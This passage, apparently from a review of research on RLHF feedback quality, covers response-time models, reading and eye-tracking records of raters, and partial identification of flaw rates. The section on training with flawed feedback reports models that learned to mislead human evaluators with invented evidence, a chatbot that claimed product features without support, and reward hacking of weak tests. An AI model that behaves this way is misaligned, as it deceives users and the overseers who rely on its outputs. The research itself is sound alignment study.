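Response times should help most when one answer nearly always wins. With a boundary of 1, the better answer gets 98.2% of the votes at a drift of 2 and 99.8% at a drift of 3, so it takes many votes to tell the two drifts apart. The mean response times, 0.48 and 0.33, are much easier to distinguish. For reward models that add up weighted features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards under ordinary training, but far more slowly under their method.

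The method needs the mean response time for each pair of answers. Most pairs get only one vote, so it has to estimate the mean from similar pairs, and a simple approach would carry errors in that estimate into the rewards. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates of both the rewards and the mean times, and design the loss so that small errors in them largely cancel. If both are off by 10%, the final rewards are off by roughly 1%. Their method did better than training on choices alone in simulations and in a partly simulated task with preferences between images. The main analysis assumes that the boundary is known and equal for all pairs.

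*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) presents a method that also covers other models of decision-making. The paper notes that researchers can often recover response times from time stamps, even in experiments that weren't designed to study them.

In a follow-up paper, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) deal with an unknown boundary and with raters who disagree. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 1.5. If the boundary is 1, A gets 53% of the votes, although the average preference slightly favours B. B's supporters decide faster, in a mean time of 0.60 compared with 0.92 for A's supporters. The paper proves that choices and times together determine the average preference, even if each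 rater is anonymous and votes only once.

The proof requires all raters to share the same boundary, which the method estimates from the fastest choices. Such choices happen mainly when random noise carries the evidence to the boundary, so their rarity shows how high the boundary is. Reading time would distort this estimate unless the developer subtracted it from the response times first, because nobody can choose within a second if the answers take a minute to read.

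One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate of how people weigh money against delay had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.994 using choices alone. The target was an average of estimates from each person's choices, so the test shows that response times help to average over people, but not that they reveal anything people overlooked.

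*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to predict new people's choices from a few examples, without retraining the model. In simulations, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5% for a new kind of rater, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for familiar kinds. The researchers also used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. Given 16 examples from someone in a new group, the model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without them.

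These results are promising, but the foods and payments had no hidden flaws, and people chose for themselves between options they could understand in seconds.

### Times for long answers

The drift-diffusion model may also be wrong about the boundary. According to *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), the simple version predicts response times that are too long when the options are nearly equal. One explanation is that people who haven't found a clear winner after a while conclude that the options are probably close and settle for less evidence, so the boundary falls during the decision. A developer who assumed a fixed boundary would misread these shorter times as a larger difference between the options or a less careful rater.

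Some methods assume less. *Time will tell* (2018) recovers preferences from noisy choices by using people's general tendency to choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly, and its results also cover some changing boundaries. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times. It compares choices by the same rater and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the quicker ones. On simulated data, it matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

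The method did not work with real response times from people comparing AI answers. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset in which four people judged each comparison, and scored them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Information about the strength of preferences | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
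| Response times | 47.2% |
| Raters' own statements ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Real response times were no more useful than random numbers. They correlated with text length (typically 0.47 within each rater's work) but barely with agreement among raters (−0.05 across the dataset). Comparing only texts of similar length didn't help.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's response times were less useful because they included the time raters spent stating how strong their preference was, judging several separate qualities and giving reasons. A simpler task might give more useful times, though agreement is an imperfect standard for judging them.

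### Which words did raters read?

A record of what raters read is more specific than their total response time. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, built a dataset called PreferRead from 1,000 comparisons of AI answers. Three of the 300 raters judged each comparison, which had 356 words on average. The prompt and both answers stayed blurred until the rater moved the mouse over them, so the computer could record which words each person revealed and for how long.

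In 54% of trials, raters returned to a section they had already left. They re-read the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, and the one they rejected in 25%. When they re-read anything, the last answer they looked at was usually the one they chose, possibly because they were confirming a decision they had already made.

Many raters decided before they had finished reading. Raters skipped words most often near the ends of answers, and they skipped more words in the answer they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). Several raters may therefore miss the same error near the end of an answer, even if they never communicate and all know enough to recognize it.

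Other measures are harder to interpret. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, though both groups read almost the same share of the words (57% and 58%). So spending longer on a text could mean that a rater was careful or confused. Even a clear link between reading and agreement wouldn't show which habits help people find flaws, because raters can agree on a mistake.

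Having to reveal text with the mouse may change how people read. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Rationally inattentive raters will read less if reading takes more effort, so people may skip fewer endings when the text is displayed normally.

### Eye-tracking

Eye-tracking records how people read while leaving the text visible. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of AI answers and chose between them. The dataset covers 360 prompts, and reading patterns differed between preferred and rejected answers. Participants could decline up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt they didn't know enough to judge the answers. This option removes some votes from people who would read everything and then guess, but not votes from people who don't realize they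 know too little to judge.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used ordinary webcams instead. They recorded the gaze and mouse movements of 59 online workers, who questioned AI models about topics they had chosen and then rated the answers. On average, the workers paid the most attention to the early part of an answer. When two answers appeared side by side, they read the left one faster than the right. Individuals varied widely, and some barely read the answers.

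The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a person preferred. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, while a model that also used the reading records was right 64% of the time. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze did. How far someone had read was one useful clue, because people tend to finish answers they like.

These results concern what people chose, not which answer was better. Someone who enjoys a fluent answer with an invented citation may read to the end and rate it highly. The reading record would help a model predict this mistaken rating, much as the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues predicts what people will conclude.

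Chang and colleagues also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. An AI judge scored the models' answers out of ten before and after this training. The average score rose by 0.35 points when the predictions used mouse movements and by 0.12 when they used only text. Training on the workers' stated preferences, with a slightly different method, raised it by 0.11. These gains suggest that reading records can be useful in practice, but an AI judge may miss the same flaws as the workers.

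### Is unread text unseen?

Reading records could help most with flaws that raters never reached. For a particular passage, the flaw model becomes

flag rate = flaw rate × share who read the passage × share of those readers who notice

Suppose raters flag an error in the last paragraph of 6% of answers, and every flag is correct. The flags alone imply that at least 6% of last paragraphs have an error. If the records show that raters read the last paragraph only 40% of the time, the minimum rises to 6% / 0.4, or 15%.

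This calculation assumes that errors are equally common in the paragraphs raters read and the ones they skipped. That may well be false, because raters choose when to stop. One who has already found a serious mistake may skip the ending, while another may read on because something seems suspicious. In the second case, the paragraphs raters read would have more errors than the rest, and 15% could be too high. Requiring raters to read the endings of randomly selected answers would avoid this problem. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts, which would also encourage raters to finish reading.

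Reading records don't show exactly what a rater saw. PreferRead counts a word as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, people read only 55% of the words in the answers, but people normally skip short or predictable words when they read. Deleting every unrecorded word would remove text that raters had taken in, and losing a word like "not" could reverse a sentence's meaning. It is safer to treat a whole paragraph as unseen if the rater's mouse never went near it. Webcam eye tracking is even less precise, and Chang and colleagues accepted a calibration accuracy of 70%.

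Text that a rater never saw can still affect the vote, because raters guess what it contains. After a polished opening, a rater may assume the ending is just as good. To use the belief-matrix approach of Lang and colleagues, a developer would need to know both which text the rater didn't see and what the rater guessed it contained. Reading records could help with a related proposal by Lang and Forré, in which a developer shows an AI model only what the rater saw. The records would show which paragraphs to hide, though the model might guess their contents differently from the rater.

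### Reading without noticing

Reading records don't show the last factor in the formula, which is the share of readers who notice an error in a passage they have read. The 15% in the example is the true rate only if readers notice every error. The study by Ma and colleagues suggests that they may notice very few of the errors that take some checking to find.

A developer could ask raters about what they read, such as which dose the second answer recommends in the medicine example. A rater who reports the usual dose when the text gives an overdose has misread it. A rater who reports the dose accurately but sees nothing wrong with it has understood the sentence but doesn't know the usual dose, and their reading record may look exactly like an expert's.

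## What happens when a model is trained on feedback whose assumption is false?

A developer who is wrong about what raters notice will misjudge a system's quality. Training the system on the same feedback increases that error, because training changes which flaws the system produces.

In the earlier example with invented citations, Ann flagged 180 of 1,000 answers. She caught 90% of the 200 visible flaws and none of the 100 invented citations, for an overall noticing rate of 60%. Dividing 180 by that rate gave the right total of 300.

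Now the developer trains the system to avoid Ann's flags. The visible flaws disappear, but the invented citations stay because the feedback never penalized them. Ann flags nothing, so the old correction gives 0 / 0.6 = 0 flawed answers, when 10% still have a flaw. The correction is wrong because it still uses a noticing rate of 60%, which has dropped to zero even though Ann reads exactly as before.

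Very little optimization is enough to do this. Suppose the developer discards the 180 flagged answers and gives the other 820 to a second rater with the same habits. Of those 820, 20 have visible flaws and 100 have invented citations. The second rater flags 18 of these 120 flawed answers, so the noticing rate is now 15%. A developer who still assumed the old rate of 60% would estimate 30 flawed answers instead of 120.

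Training can also replace visible flaws with hidden ones, which Leon Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If it replaced all 200 visible flaws this way, the number of flags would still fall to zero, but 30% of answers would remain flawed.

### Approval and correctness

The best-known experiment on this used small models that are now long out of date. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's output on 250 questions per task, before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes for each judgment. In the other, the model wrote a program, which ten students could test for up to ten minutes.

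The reward for the passages came from a model trained on human judgments, either of similar arguments or of general Chatbot Arena conversations. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs people rejected, before training | After training |
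|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely changed. The rejection rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the drop. People also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The errors had become harder to catch because the trained model invented more convincing evidence and its wrong programs often passed the evaluators' own tests. Ignoring false alarms, a developer who used the old rejection rates to estimate the number of wrong outputs from the new rejections would have counted only 56% to 74% of them.

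As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness. Correctness then improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect came from faults in the set-up. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received such a short piece of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found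 that the set-up had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic supervision.

The critique is a good reason not to treat these numbers as typical of RLHF. It does less to undermine the narrower claim that training on a reward that doesn't measure correctness can make errors harder for people to notice. The evaluators could read the passage, which the reward models could not, and they still rejected fewer errors. The rerun suggests that the problem shrinks when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it.

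*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot sees the specifications of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer's true utility is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. A larger language model played the customers and rated the chatbot. When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

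In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers controlled what the specifications revealed about the feature the customer wanted.

| What the specifications showed | Chatbot claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

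The three situations were equally common, so the share of positive claims with no support rose from 27% to 61%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal probabilities and concluded that training had mostly made its statements less truthful, rather than making those probabilities less accurate.

Training on flawed feedback doesn't always make hidden flaws more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used automatic tests instead of human raters. A weak set of tests resembles a rater with a fixed blind spot, since it accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 tasks in two ways, rewarding it with either the original tests (about three per task) or roughly a hundred extra ones. After 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and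 close to half of the suspect programs they accepted were wrong. But such acceptances were already as common in the first few steps as they were later in training.

Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. The same happens in the opening example, where the invented citations stay at 100 while the visible flaws disappear. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs, and larger models may have more ways to exploit weak tests.

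Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with raters on comparisons it hasn't seen, but this can miss these problems. In *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed this accuracy. The check can also miss a bias that the raters share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), people picked the best and worst of four answers. They chose a biased answer as best and an unbiased one as worst in 36% of samples, and they did the reverse in only 1.3%. They may have liked something else that came with the bias, but a reward model that learned to favour biased answers would still agree with them.

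### What a minimum noticing rate can establish

A developer who knows only the minimum share of flaws that raters notice can still put an upper limit on the flaw rate. If raters flag 18% of answers, raise no false alarms and notice at least half of all flaws, then between 18% and 36% of answers are flawed. The true rate in the opening example, 30%, is within this range.

Molinari describes how economists who work with partial identification start with what the data alone imply, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range. When results are reported this way, a reader who doubts the minimum noticing rate can see that only the upper limit of 36% has to be discarded.

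Molinari also distinguishes sharp ranges, which contain only values that fit the data and the assumptions, from outer ranges, which may include some that don't. Suppose raters may wrongly flag up to 4% of sound answers. Subtracting 4% from 18% gives a quick estimate that at least 14% of answers have a flaw. But only sound answers can cause false alarms, so the exact minimum is (0.18 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or 14.6%. The 14% estimate is enough to reject a system if the limit is 10%.

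A minimum noticing rate that held before training can be badly misleading afterward. Once training removes the visible flaws, raters flag nothing. If the developer still assumes that raters notice at least half of all flaws, the estimated flaw rate ranges from 0 / 1 to 0 / 0.5, which is zero at both ends. The estimate looks exact, although 10% of answers are flawed. Without the outdated minimum, zero flags would be consistent with any flaw rate from 0 to 100%.

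An assumption about training could replace the one about raters. Before training, at most 36% of answers had a flaw and raters flagged 18%, so they missed flaws in at most 18% of answers. If training adds no hidden flaws, that limit still holds, and the flaw rate after training is between 0 and 18%, which includes the true rate of 10%. But Wen and colleagues found that people missed more errors after training even on the same questions, so this assumption needs separate evidence.

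Measuring the flaw rate again after training is safer. If experts check 100 randomly chosen answers from the trained system and find flaws in ten, the flaw rate is between roughly 5% and 18%, with 95% confidence. The experts must be able to recognize invented citations, and planted errors are a substitute only if they resemble the trained system's own. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot faulty programs. It was almost perfect on programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty ones, but little better than chance on errors that arose from training on human feedback.

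### When more options mean less attention

Economists have also studied what can be inferred from choices by assuming only that attention changes in a certain direction. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) assume that adding options never makes people more likely to consider an existing option. In their basic model, everyone has the same preferences and chooses the best option they considered.

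Suppose 30% of raters choose A when the only alternative is B, but 40% choose A when C is also available. This means that B is better than A. At least 40% considered A when C was available, since that many chose it. Adding C can't have increased attention to A, so at least 40% also considered A when the only alternative was B. Only 30% chose it then, so at least 10% considered A and chose B, which they wouldn't have done if A were better.

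A different assumption about attention can lead to a different conclusion. An earlier model assumes that removing an option never makes people less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. Cattaneo and colleagues compare the two models on these choices:

| Options available | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| A and B | 80% | 20% | – |
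| A and C | 80% | – | 20% |
| B and C | – | 50% | 50% |

The attention overload model implies that A is better than both B and C, because each of them loses support when A is its only rival. The earlier model implies contradictory preferences in this case. In that model, B can lose support when C is removed only if some people had considered both and preferred B. But C also loses support when B is removed, which implies the opposite preference.

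Most preference data consist of pairs, and the attention overload assumption alone isn't enough to infer raters' preferences from pairs. Even a 95% vote for A could come from raters who considered only A. The developer would also need a direct limit on how many raters consider only one answer. For example, if at most 60% of raters consider only A, a 70% vote for A shows that some raters considered both answers and preferred A.

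A false assumption is harder to detect when raters' preferences differ. In *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2021) prove that the earlier model's assumption about attention can't rule out any pattern of choices by itself. Neither can the assumption that the mix of preferences stays the same whatever the options. Together, the two assumptions do rule out some patterns.

Choices can reveal much more about people's preferences if we assume that everyone considers some minimum number of options. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) first applied a standard model, in which removing an option that someone hasn't considered doesn't change their choice. Under this model, the choices of 63% of the people in an experiment revealed no preferences. When the model also assumed that everyone considers at least two options, every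 person's choices revealed some preferences. Overall, they revealed about a third of the preferences that they would have revealed if full attention were assumed. Of the people whose choices fitted the standard model, fewer than 1% failed to fit the stricter one. But when there are only two answers, the added assumption means that raters consider both, which the developer was trying not to assume.

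These models also assume that anyone who considers an option knows how much they like it. A rater who reads an answer containing a dangerous dose and sees nothing wrong counts as having considered it, so the models treat a vote for that answer as a real preference. The models are better suited to cases where raters never opened an answer than to cases where they read it and missed an error.

### Choosing for the worst case

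A developer who can only narrow the reward to a range of possibilities must still choose which system to train or release. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose calculating each option's largest loss under any reward that fits the feedback, then choosing the option whose largest loss is smallest. When the choice is how a system should act, the loss is regret, which measures how much worse the chosen behavior is than the best available one.

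Suppose the developer knows that raters notice at least half of the flaws in system P and at least 90% of those in system Q.

| System | Flag rate | Possible flaw rate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18% | 18% to 36% | 9 points (36 − 27) |
| Q | 27% | 27% to 30% | 12 points (30 − 18) |

P has the lower maximum regret, but Q has the lower maximum flaw rate. A developer of medical software would probably choose Q, because the harm to patients depends on how many answers are wrong, not on how the alternative would have done.

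The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those the developer considers. If raters actually notice only 30% of the flaws in P, its flaw rate is 60%, far outside the range. Lazzati and Metelli add that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large, and the developer must then get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. They prove that their method efficiently estimates how much better one policy is than another, but their experiment is only a small illustration.

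A practical version is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a large reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the true score of every answer. The approach did much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with ones of 70 million, and came close to the best method they tried. It takes more compute, because every reward model has to run during training. It also can't fix a blind spot that all the reward models learned from the same raters.

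### Training less or collecting new labels

Stopping training early helps only if further training would do harm. In the opening example it would not, because removing a visible flaw is a real improvement. But suppose each round halves the number of visible flaws and adds 40 hidden ones.

| Round | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Total | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 180 |
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 240 | 90 |
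| 2 | 50 | 180 | 230 | 45 |
| 3 | 25 | 220 | 245 | about 23 |

The developer should stop after the second round but can't tell this from the number of flags, which keeps falling. Stopping after the first round would be more cautious but would leave ten more flawed answers than stopping after the second. To find the best stopping point, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the flags.

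Wolf and colleagues saw a similar reversal. They used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved the language model from its starting point. In the first round, the true score collapsed and turned negative beyond a distance of about 200. They then collected new labels on the trained model's answers, trained a new reward model and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. With new labels, the true score stayed positive even at large distances. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, although training the reward model then takes more computation each round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap between the learned reward and the true one remained after four.

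Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice, but it gave up the progress from earlier rounds. Models that continued from a badly over-optimized version often failed to recover.

These results show that new labels can correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, but not whether they can correct the raters' own mistakes. The simulated rater had no blind spots because it defined what counted as a good answer. In the opening example, the same rater would give 1,000 passes in a new round of labeling.

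New labels are more useful if raters can see something they couldn't see before. *RLHS* tested this by showing raters a simulation of what happened after a purchase, so they could discover, for example, that a television lacked the promised 8K resolution. With this feedback, true utility rose during training and ended above zero. An online study with real people also found higher utility and satisfaction than with ordinary feedback. The method requires a simulator, and raters learn only about problems that the simulator reproduces. For the answer with the tenfold overdose, the simulator would have to correctly predict the dose's effect on a patient.
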